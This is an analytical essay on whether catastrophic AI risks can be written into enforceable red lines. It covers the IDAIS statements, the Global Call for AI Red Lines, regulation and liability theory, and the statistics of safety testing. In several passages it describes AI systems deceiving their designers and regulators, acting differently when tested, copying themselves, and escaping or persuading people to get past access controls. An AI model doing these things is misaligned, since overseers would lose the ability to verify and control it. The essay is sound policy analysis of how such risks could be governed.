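# Can catastrophic AI outcomes be specified as enforceable red lines?

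## What a red line is, and which ones have been proposed for AI

A red line for AI is a limit that holds whatever the benefit of crossing it. Most regulators instead weigh harms against benefits, so a medicine with serious side effects may still go on sale if it helps enough patients. International law contains a few red lines for older technologies, including the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Since 2023, groups of scientists, campaigners and former heads of state have asked governments to agree on equivalents for AI. Their lists tend to include systems that copy themselves without permission, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or attack computer networks on their own.

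The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build these models, and the rest of the world uses them. The catastrophes that worry the signatories have not happened, so nobody can define the limit from past cases. It is unclear whether a government could write such a limit precisely enough to enforce it, or whether it could in practice enforce only the surrounding duties to test models, document the results and let inspectors in.

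### Five kinds of rule

The phrase "red line" covers rules that work in different ways. Help with a biological weapon is a convenient example, since it appears on nearly every list of proposed red lines.

A government could start with an outcome rule, which forbids a result but leaves open how to avoid it. For example, the rule could forbid developers from letting their AI contribute to a biological attack. Letting developers choose the method makes some sense, because they know their own systems better than any official does. But the rule is broken only by an attack or, at best, by a plot that the police interrupt. An investigator then has to work out whether the AI's contribution mattered or the attackers would have succeeded using textbooks.

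A capability limit applies earlier, because it forbids building or releasing a system that can do a named thing, whether or not the system ever does it. For example, it might forbid releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous pathogen. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give a reason for intervening at this point: a model acquires its abilities in training, and every product that other firms build on it inherits them. The drawback is that somebody has to decide how much guidance is too much, and for whom, and then test for it. Much of the same knowledge is also useful to people who make vaccines.

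A use ban forbids people or organisations to use AI for a named purpose, such as developing a biological weapon. Prosecutors know how to handle this kind of rule. It binds the user and places no obligations on the company that trained the model.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards. For biological weapons, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Once the uplift for a novice passes a stated level, the developer must take steps such as filtering the model's answers and protecting its files against theft before releasing it. AI companies' own safety frameworks consist largely of these thresholds. People often call the thresholds red lines, but a developer may cross one once the safeguards are in place.

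The last type is the process rule, which requires steps such as testing, documentation, audit or reporting but does not itself fix the result. For example, before releasing a model, a developer must test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, write up the findings, have an outside auditor check them and send the report to an authority. Breaches are easy to detect because the authority can check whether the report exists. But a developer can comply with every step and still release a model that helps somebody make a weapon.

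Writers often use a coarser division, between uses and behaviours. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, defines a use as anything humans do with the technology, and a behaviour as an action the system must not take even if a user requests it. Its example of a behaviour is an AI agent spying through webcams to fulfil a legitimate request for help. In the vocabulary above, a ban on a behaviour is an outcome rule that forbids an act by the machine. Russell and his colleagues expect authorities to enforce use lines after the event, with penalties, and behaviour lines partly in advance, through design requirements.

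They also say that a good red line should forbid well-defined, measurable behaviour that is obviously unacceptable, and should apply in the same way across places and times. They concede that several of their nine examples fall short, including the widely supported line against advice on weapons of mass destruction. Whether such advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows, so a paragraph of chemistry that is useless to one reader can be decisive for another.

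Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by banning particular uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions address what a person or organisation does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They conclude that such rules can be enforced only after harm occurs. The best-known list of red lines, drawn up by scientists, instead focuses on the systems themselves.

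### The five Beijing lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Russell convened the first near Oxford in October 2023 with Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The participants recommended defining red lines and requiring operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Five months later, in Beijing, the group listed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, described the list as non-exhaustive.

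The first red line concerns replication and improvement. No system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and the signatories apply this to new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. The words "able to" make this a capability limit, which is odd because copying takes the same technical skill with or without approval. A model that can move its own files to another machine when an engineer asks can presumably do so unasked, unless something outside the model prevents it. Read strictly, the line therefore forbids the skill altogether. A looser reading would allow the skill but require controls around any system that has it, which turns the line into a rule about company security.

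The signatories do not specify whether "approval" means that a manager has to approve each copy or may approve ten thousand at once. "Assistance" is a matter of degree, which matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. If a laboratory's models write most of the code for their successors while staff choose the goals and sign off the results, the laboratory has plainly given approval, but it is unclear how much of the work staff must do themselves for their part to count as "assistance".

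The line on power seeking is an outcome rule under which no system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence". The rule depends on the meaning of "unduly". An agent that rents extra computing time to finish a job on schedule has increased its resources, but most people would call that ordinary work. To call a larger gain undue, an inspector needs a baseline for how much power a system of that kind should have, and nobody has proposed a unit for measuring that power. Of the five lines, this one is the furthest from anything a court could apply.

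On weapons, the signatories say that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This falls between an outcome rule and a capability limit, because it forbids a change in what people can do, which can happen long before anybody builds a weapon. To apply it, someone would have to set a threshold for "substantially" and decide which actors to consider, since a model may greatly help a novice and add nothing for a state laboratory, or the reverse. The signatories mention only design, but an attacker also has to obtain materials, produce the agent and deliver it. They add that systems should not violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions, but those treaties bind states, so only a government could breach them.

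The cyberattack line limits a capability but defines it partly by its outcome. It rules out any system that can, without human help, mount attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". An evaluator can watch a model attack a practice network and see whether a human had to help, but the size of the loss depends on the victim as much as on the model. The same attack might empty one company's accounts and fail against another's defences. The signatories give no sum for "serious", and "equivalent harm" would have to cover everything from a hospital outage to a stolen database.

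The last red line, on deception, protects the other four. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the lines on replication, power, weapons and cyberattacks. This too is a capability limit, and it is especially hard to check, because a system that fully crosses it has by definition misled the people whose job is to notice. They can catch clumsy or occasional deception, but the line covers only the ability to deceive consistently. A clean test result could therefore come from either an honest system or one that has fully crossed the line.

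The signatories asked researchers to make the lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them, which implies that they did not consider the lines operational in March 2024. The rest of their statement proposes process rules for enforcement. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit would check whether a country's domestic rules meet a global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show, through empirical tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

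### From Venice to Shanghai

The burden on developers took up one sentence in Beijing, but it became the centre of the proposal at the Venice meeting six months later, in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each frontier developer to show its own country's authorities that its systems, both in development and in use, will not cross red lines such as the five set out in Beijing.

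Under the scheme, authorities would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be near a red line. A model below them would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The Venice signatories want the safety case to be a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community because, they say, testing can alert people to a risk but gives only a coarse picture of a model. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. After release, automated checks would confirm that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and would shut the model down if somebody ran it in conditions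 that the case did not cover.

This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about where a line lies. When measurements are crude, it helps to set the warning threshold below the dangerous level and to put the burden of proof on the party with the most information. But the wording is still vague. A developer who has to show that its model will never "unduly" gain influence must first propose a meaning for the word, and the authority must accept it. Companies and regulators would then negotiate definitions country by country, rather than governments settling them in the treaty. The signatories seem aware of this, since they call for more scientific consensus on the red lines as a condition of putting the scheme into practice.

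Apart from the approval stage, the Venice proposal is mostly procedural. If outside experts may reject a safety case on its merits, they can still refuse a developer who has filed every document, based on their judgement of the system itself.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt mainly with deception. Its participants declared that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The series' summary, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists three demands: safety assurance from developers; "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification; and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, describes these lines as behavioural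 in its *Special Edition* (2025).

The Shanghai demand differs in kind from three of the Beijing lines because it limits what a system does, while they limit what a system is "able to" do. One plausible reason is the declaration about existing systems. If some models can already work against their makers' controls, a strict capability limit on deception would forbid products that companies already sell, whereas a behavioural line would allow them as long as they did not act on that ability. The drawback is that violations of a behavioural line are harder to detect. An evaluator can test for an ability before release, at least in principle, but can observe a prohibited act only once it occurs, in a test or in the world. The Shanghai demand calls for "verifiable" lines without giving a method for verifying them.

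By the 2026 London dialogue, the participants had turned to misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they warned that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. The priorities in Tsinghua's account are protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on frontier models and improving evaluation, all of which are easier to start on than a prohibition.

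### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent appeal to governments is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CHAI runs with two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The organisers counted more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), and now list over 300 and over 90. Senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in their own names.

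The text calls for governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines that is operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' timetable ends that year with either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement opening them. Neither is an operational agreement, so even meeting the timetable in full would miss the call's deadline as worded.

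The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They do not endorse any particular red line and leave definitions to a dialogue between scientists and diplomats, but the 2026 version of their site gives ten examples, six of uses and four of behaviours.

| Example | Kind of rule | What needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| No handing of nuclear launch or critical command decisions to AI | Use ban, aimed at governments | Which decisions are "critical" |
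| No lethal weapons without human control and accountability | Use ban | "Meaningful human control" |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | Use ban | The scale at which surveillance is "mass" |
| No AI that passes for a human without disclosure | Use ban, aimed at whoever deploys the system | Rather little: the user got a notice or did not |
| No child sexual abuse material, no hidden manipulation of minors | Use ban, with process rules attached | "Manipulative" |
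| No manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts | Capability limit joined to a use ban | "Demonstrably exceed" |
| No uncontrolled release of cyber agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability limit on paper, closer to a capability threshold in effect | "Uncontrolled" |
| No deployment of systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction | Capability limit on release | "Facilitate" |
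| No systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without authorisation | Capability limit | "Significantly" |
| No systems that humans cannot shut down at once after losing control | Capability limit, stated as a required design feature | "Immediately" |

The cyber example is the most detailed that the organisers have produced. It covers at least three things: mass social-engineering attacks that novices could run to harvest passwords, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. An evaluator could build tests for the first two. The third depends on how fast the world's software maintainers work, so a model could cross the line because they got slower. The prohibition also covers only "uncontrolled" release, so, as with a capability threshold, a developer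 could still release such an agent under controls.

The weapons example shows that a red line can also be worded too broadly. The Beijing signatories wrote "substantially increase", while the Global Call uses "facilitate" with no qualifier. This avoids a dispute over how large an increase counts as substantial, but read literally it covers any model that explains chemistry competently. On replication, the Global Call drops the Beijing requirement of human assistance and keeps only authorisation. A company could therefore let its current model develop the next one entirely on its own without crossing the line, as long as the company gave permission.

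Permission also matters in several of the other examples. The absolute requirement in the lines on nuclear command, lethal weapons and shutdown is that a human decides, so an inspector has to judge whether the human's decision was genuine. The children's example is even more procedural, because the line itself requires child-rights impact assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards.

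The campaign's organisers count the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as red lines already being put into operation. OpenAI has undertaken to halt further development of models above its critical level of cyber-offence until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies likewise promised to name thresholds at which risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Both are capability thresholds that depend on safeguards, so neither would meet the campaign's own definition of a red line, which applies "under any circumstances".

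### Where the workshops agreed

After leaving the definitions open, the organisers sought agreement on them at six workshops, held in five countries within six months, with officials, civil society groups and researchers from frontier companies. They report that the same six domains came up independently at every workshop: uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety.

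The workshops were not fully independent, because the same campaign convened them and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI red lines have probably read the existing lists. The agreement also covers only broad categories. Nearly everyone can accept that AI should not help with biological weapons, but as the Beijing wording shows, it is harder to agree on what counts as helping.

The fullest record comes from one of the six, a closed session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025 with 76 experts from sixteen countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists seven domains from the session. It adds human rights and control of critical infrastructure to the campaign's headings, and combines manipulation with children's safety. According to the paper, the specific lines had notable support but not full consensus.

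Some of those lines are much more concrete than the Beijing ones. Participants discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) in real time, to keep AI from improving faster than people can follow. They also discussed limiting loss of control by denying advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud services. An inspector could check these access rules by looking at how a company has configured its systems, without needing a theory of the model's motives. Participants also recognized that a capable model might find a back door or persuade a person to get what it cannot reach.

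The proposed red line for biological and chemical weapons was broad. Guardrails would stop models from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that "could be used" to make such agents. Much of ordinary biology could be used that way, so a developer would need either a narrower list or a very cautious model. Several participants preferred to base this line on the existing weapons conventions and extend those to AI through court rulings, which would at least start from prohibitions that states have already accepted.

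The recorded hurdles are mostly about defining red lines and checking compliance. AI self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any cut-off looks arbitrary. A system might behave well in tests while pursuing other goals in the background. Where a rule requires a human in the loop, it is hard to tell whether that person is exercising judgement or rubber-stamping. On manipulation, participants disagreed about what would count as "material". Several also argued that the industry's push for quantifiable evidence before acting could leave systemic harms permanently unaddressed.

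The strong consensus was instead for mandatory evaluation of models before release by third parties fully independent of the industry. Participants also backed technical measures that would make a developer's claims about its training runs hard to alter afterwards. They broadly agreed that gradual harmonisation through existing laws, procurement rules and coalitions was more practical than waiting for a treaty, although the Global Call, which The Future Society helps to run, asks governments for an international agreement within a year. One proposal tried to build a substantive standard into the process. Governments would set acceptable levels of risk, licensed private certifiers would test models against them, and a developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate.

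### Three questions to put to any proposed line

The proposals differ in wording, ambition and kind, but the same three questions can sort them.

One test of a red line is whether an outsider, meaning a regulator, auditor, rival government or anyone else without a stake in the developer's answer, can say in advance what counts as crossing it. A fair trial would be to give two outsiders the same model and the same text and see whether they reach the same verdict. For a line on biological weapons, they would need to know which users and pathogens it covers, how much uplift crosses it, and whether uplift is measured against a search engine or a trained colleague. They would also need a reason for setting the threshold there. That takes a hazard model, which lays out the steps from a system's abilities to a catastrophe and gives a likelihood for each. Where the hazard is poorly understood, those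 likelihoods are guesses. According to the forum post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, when a line isn't defined in advance, the capability arrives, the company deploys it, and only then does the argument about definitions begin. The post is a polemic by a critic of red lines, but vague wording does make that sequence more likely.

Whether a crossing can be detected before it causes harm depends heavily on the kind of rule. Evidence that someone has broken a use ban usually arrives with the misuse. A capability limit can be tested before release, but the results are reliable only if the tests draw out what the model can really do and the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Testing before release may be too late for a ban on replication, because the model could replicate on the company's own computers months earlier.

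A red line has been reduced to process rules when those rules are the only part of it that an authority can enforce. The prohibition formally remains, but developers are fined only for missing tests and late reports. Every serious proposal includes process rules, because nobody can enforce a limit on a property that isn't directly visible without requiring someone to check for it. Their presence alone therefore doesn't show that a red line has been reduced to process. The line still limits more than process if a developer that has completed every required step can lose permission to release its model because of what the tests found.

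## Theory: why rules against rare disasters tend to become rules about process

Scholars of regulation have studied when a government can simply forbid a bad result in a dangerous industry and when it has to supervise how firms work instead, and rare disasters are the hard case. Applied to AI, this work supports a strong but not conclusive argument that a red line against catastrophe will end up as a set of process rules.

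### What a regulator can aim at

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by whether they target an organisation's planning, its actions or its results. Performance-based rules, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, target results, so they are outcome rules. Technology-based rules target actions by prescribing equipment or working steps. Management-based rules are process rules, which target planning by requiring a firm to identify its hazards, write a plan to control them, train its staff and monitor the results.

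Where the government can measure results cheaply, it can forbid the harmful ones and let each firm decide how to avoid them. Where firms have similar operations and the technology is stable, officials can work out one good method and require every firm to use it. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for regulating management.

Their examples include meat inspection. US inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring processors to identify every point at which they could control contamination, set their own limit for each, monitor it and keep records. The US workplace safety agency had adopted a similar rule for hazardous chemicals in 1992, after the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people. That rule requires firms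 to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years.

Frontier AI seems to belong in the same category. The catastrophe that a red line forbids has never happened, so nobody can measure how close a company came to it. Prescribing one method for all companies may not work either, even though only a few build the most capable models. Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as a kind of difference, and a safeguard that suits this year's models may not suit next year's.

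The comparison makes AI regulation look better than it is in two ways. First, the meat rule is backed by an outcome rule. Inspectors can take samples, and a firm that ships contaminated meat breaks the law however good its plan was. The closest equivalent for AI is a test of the model, but test scores are much less closely linked to catastrophe than bacteria are to food poisoning. Second, the case for management-based rules assumes that the firm understands the risk better than the government does. A meat processor probably does. An AI developer knows its training methods better than any official, but it may know less than an epidemiologist or an intelligence agency about how somebody would carry out a biological attack.

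Coglianese and Lazer also warn that firms will probably skip whatever is expensive unless the regulator can get them to take the public goal seriously when they plan, and then to carry out the plans. For example, a Massachusetts law requires firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plans.

Outcome rules have their own weaknesses, even where a regulator can measure something. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that they work poorly when officials cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes his examples. Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits for seven years with software that cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open, and adults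 who struggled with the caps left the bottles open. Early air bags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults.

An AI developer could fall into each of these traps. It might train a model to refuse the questions in a known test but not similar ones, or make the model so cautious that vaccine researchers switch to a less careful competitor. The Volkswagen problem could arise even without fraud by the company, if the model behaved differently under test.

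### Why lawsuits are not enough

A government could instead write no rules in advance and let victims sue. In theory, a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and no official needs to understand the technology. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that bear on the choice between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers' knowledge of their own systems favours lawsuits. But the victims of a pandemic might never learn that an AI model had helped the person who started it, and no company could pay for the harm.

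*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes what happens when the harm a firm causes exceeds its assets. Its example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Because the utility can never pay more than it has, it treats a loss of billions as a loss of $100 million.

In the model, a firm spends x on care, and spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, but a firm with assets y smaller than L can lose only y. If it considers only expected cost, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and below some level it takes none. It may also go into business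 when its benefits exceed x + p(x)y but fall short of the full cost to society, x + p(x)L.

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and each year runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million, because it can't pay more than its assets. A safeguard that halves the risk for $1 billion a year would save the public $5 billion a year on average and the developer $50 million. A developer that considered only its expected legal bill would not buy the safeguard.

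Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less than due care. Taking due care removes the liability, which is a stronger incentive than making a payment less likely. But to apply the rule, a court has to decide what due care would have been. In a case against an AI developer, the court would have to judge the developer's tests and safeguards, so the more effective kind of liability is already partly about process.

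The obvious remedies have similar limits. Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay premiums that reflect the expected harm. But in Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes no care if its insurer can't observe what it does. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and dilutes them otherwise. An AI insurer would therefore have to inspect the developer, much as a regulator would, and also set a premium for an event that has never happened. A government could require a minimum level of assets, but no company has enough to cover a pandemic. Criminal penalties can deter executives even when their company has nothing left to lose, but prosecution still comes after the disaster.

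Lawsuits can't serve as a red line against an irreversible harm, but they are still useful alongside regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and lawsuits give diluted incentives.

### How a prohibition turns into process rules

The argument that red lines collapse into process has four steps:

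1. Some harms are irreversible and larger than anyone could pay for. Punishment afterwards comes too late, so the rule has to apply before the harm.
2. Before the harm there is only a precursor, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Legislators therefore have to forbid the precursor.
3. Inspectors can't see an ability directly. They infer it from tests, and nobody knows how the test results relate to the chance of a catastrophe.
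4. A regulator who can't tell from the results whether a model is too dangerous ends up judging whether the tests were thorough and the safeguards reasonable. The enforceable part of the law then consists of duties to test, document and protect.

The claim about irreversibility is strongest for engineered pandemics and loss of control. It is weaker for cyberattacks, since companies recover from most of them. A government could plausibly enforce an outcome rule for cyberattacks with penalties large enough to deter developers, at least when a developer could afford to compensate for the damage.

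Other industries also have to rely on precursors. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a study by a US expert committee, notes that changes in the risk of rare disasters seldom show up in incident data. It suggests that regulators and industry could instead track near misses, which happen more often. However, regulators still need some idea of how often a near miss turns into a disaster, and there is no record for AI from which to estimate this.

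The weakest step in the argument is the one from uncertain tests to a law that consists only of process. Uncertainty doesn't prevent a legislature from setting a numerical limit. Speeding is an offence even on an empty road, and the police don't have to show that a crash was likely. An AI authority could similarly prohibit the release of any model that scored above a fixed mark on a named test, which would be a crude capability limit.

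A numerical threshold is hard to defend. Coglianese points out that businesses and environmental groups often sue the US Environmental Protection Agency over its emissions standards, even though emissions are fairly easy to measure. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would ask why the threshold is 60 rather than 70. The authority would have to justify its choice, and how well it could do so depends on what tests can show about rare events.

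### What clean tests can show

Suppose a model does something forbidden with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others. The probability of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set this equal to 5% and solve for p. For small p, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

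A run of 300 clean trials excludes only violation rates above about 1%, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. To exclude a rate of one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million clean trials, and a single violation raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

How hard it is to run 3 million trials depends on the test, and the tests that are easiest to repeat are also the least like the catastrophes. If each trial takes a minute, a thousand copies of the model can finish in about two days. If each is a day-long task on a simulated company network, they take more than 8,000 machine-years. A trial in which novices try to follow a model's laboratory instructions would need more volunteers than most cities have people.

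Even a violation rate of one in a million conversations may be too high. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, that rate gives about 100 violations a day. Most would presumably be harmless, but the regulator would need to know what fraction weren't.

Trials of AI systems are rarely independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and generate many variations of each, and a model that behaves well in one variation will probably behave well in the others. Suppose 300 trials consist of 10 scenarios with 30 variations each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual correction for clustered samples, these trials carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 15%.

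The trials are also rarely representative of real use. Testers try the questions they think of, while attackers keep searching for whatever works and then share it. After release, other companies connect the model to tools and data the testers never had. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Even 3 million clean trials would then show only how it behaves in tests, because the formula assumes that the violation rate is the same in tests and in real use.

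These problems apply mainly to showing that something won't happen. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network once, the tester knows that it can. If it fails 300 times, it may have failed because the tester gave it poor instructions or too small a budget. So testers can prove that a model has crossed a capability limit much more easily than that it hasn't. It therefore matters a great deal whether the authority has to prove danger or the developer has to prove safety.

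### What hazard models are missing

Other industries estimate the risk of a rare disaster without relying on disaster-free trials of the whole system. A 1975 US study of nuclear reactors broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the probabilities. A hazard model for AI would do the same for a threat such as a biological attack, estimating how many people would attempt one, how many would get past each stage, and how much an AI model would improve their chances.

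For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts to identify the obstacles. They focus on catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, with some attention to loss of control. They note that developers' capability thresholds are largely qualitative, and write that the phrase "meaningful uplift" correctly identifies a worrying area but "lacks the quantitative operationalization needed for consistent enforcement".

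A better test score doesn't solve this. Jackson and colleagues treat a model's abilities as sources of risk, not measurements of it, because the harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well the target can defend itself. A nuclear engineer can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model can fail, or help someone cause harm, in ways nobody has listed. Risk models that cover only some of the scenarios tend to underestimate the total risk. Participants worried that many current methods therefore give only lower bounds, while an authority needs an upper bound to certify that a system is safe.

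The estimates for separate steps are also hard to combine, because most current models treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice with AI help has a 10% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000 if the steps are independent, but 1 in 10 if the same underlying ability determines success at every step. Jackson and colleagues think that AI abilities are probably highly correlated, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is likely also to be good at hiding it. Modelling the correlations properly takes data that mostly don't exist, and even ten quantities have 45 pairwise correlations.

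The estimate also can't be checked against past events, as an insurer checks a flood model against flood records, because no AI catastrophe has occurred and nobody has good records of near misses. Even comparing AI-assisted attackers with unaided ones is becoming harder, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that leave no trace. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model separately, for example by comparing its estimates with experiments in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. This would help with individual steps but couldn't confirm the overall estimate.

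The workshop found many open problems in risk modelling, but it also described less demanding uses of hazard models. Two models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. A developer can use that ranking to decide which safeguard to add first, but it isn't enough for a court to determine where the line is. This suggests that regulators drift towards process rules, even when they would like to do more, because the available evidence is better suited to comparing precautions than to measuring danger.

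### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A common response to this uncertainty, shared by Stuart Russell and the Venice signatories, is to put the burden of proof on the developer. On this view, a company that can't show its system is safe should build something it understands better.

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, including Russell, go further for agents that learn to plan over long periods in pursuit of a reward (*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, *Science*, 2024). A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over, so passing would be weak evidence of safety. The researchers conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents above a certain level of capability, and should control the resources needed to build them.

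If the developer has to prove that a model is safe, the difficulty of ruling out rare failures works in the regulator's favour. If the law requires a violation rate below one in a million, 300 clean trials come nowhere near showing that, and the model stays off the market without anyone having to prove it dangerous. Regulators can therefore enforce limits on outcomes as well as paperwork requirements.

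An authority that shifts the burden of proof still has to say what evidence it would accept. Coglianese lists the burden of proof and the specificity of the required outcome among the ways performance-based rules differ. Shifting the burden leaves a word like "unduly" as vague as before. An authority that set a limit of one in a million would also have to say whether it meant per conversation, per user or per year, and why.

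If no existing method can meet the standard, the rule amounts to a ban on the whole class of systems, and legislators then have to define the class. Cohen and colleagues' emphasis on resources helps them do this, since an inspector can measure computing power more easily than danger. But a definition based on computing power also covers harmless systems that use a lot of it and misses dangerous ones that use less. If the authority instead lowers the standard to something developers can meet, it is running a licensing system in which experts weigh evidence about tests and safeguards. The burden of proof therefore produces a real prohibition only where a government is willing to do without a class of systems until someone can show that they are safe, which is hard when businesses already depend on them.

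### Forbidding an act instead of a harm

A legislature could avoid the hazard model by forbidding specific acts by an AI system, such as copying itself to a computer outside the company without permission or breaking into a network. These acts happen before any catastrophe, and an investigator can often establish them from computer logs. Nobody has to estimate how likely they were to lead to disaster, just as a court doesn't ask how likely a particular burglary was to end in violence.

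This also helps with Shavell's problem. An unauthorised copy that engineers delete within an hour does little damage, so the law can set a penalty the developer can pay. The authority could impose it whatever precautions the developer took, so it would not have to judge them. Because such acts should be far more common than catastrophes, the penalties could influence behaviour before anything irreversible happens. For replication and cyberattacks, this seems to me the most convincing reply to the collapse argument.

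A heavy automatic penalty for the first unauthorised copy of an AI system has two weaknesses. It gives developers a reason not to look for violations, or not to report them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith, and a government would probably need something similar here, such as a much lower penalty for violations that developers report themselves. The penalty is also of little use if nobody can delete the copy, and a sufficiently capable system might need to escape only once, so the authority would still want to check the company's security beforehand.

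Some red lines also describe acts that are not wrong in themselves. As Russell and his colleagues conceded, the danger of weapons advice depends on who receives it, so an inspector again needs the hazard model. Manipulation raises the same difficulty because ordinary advertising also changes people's minds.

### A crude line that everyone can see

The remaining reply is that a clear line is worth having even though any line will be somewhat arbitrary. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't negotiate often settle on whichever option stands out to all of them. One of his examples is poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The limit was useful because each side could see what the other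 would regard as a violation, even though some uses of gas might have done less harm than the bombs both sides dropped.

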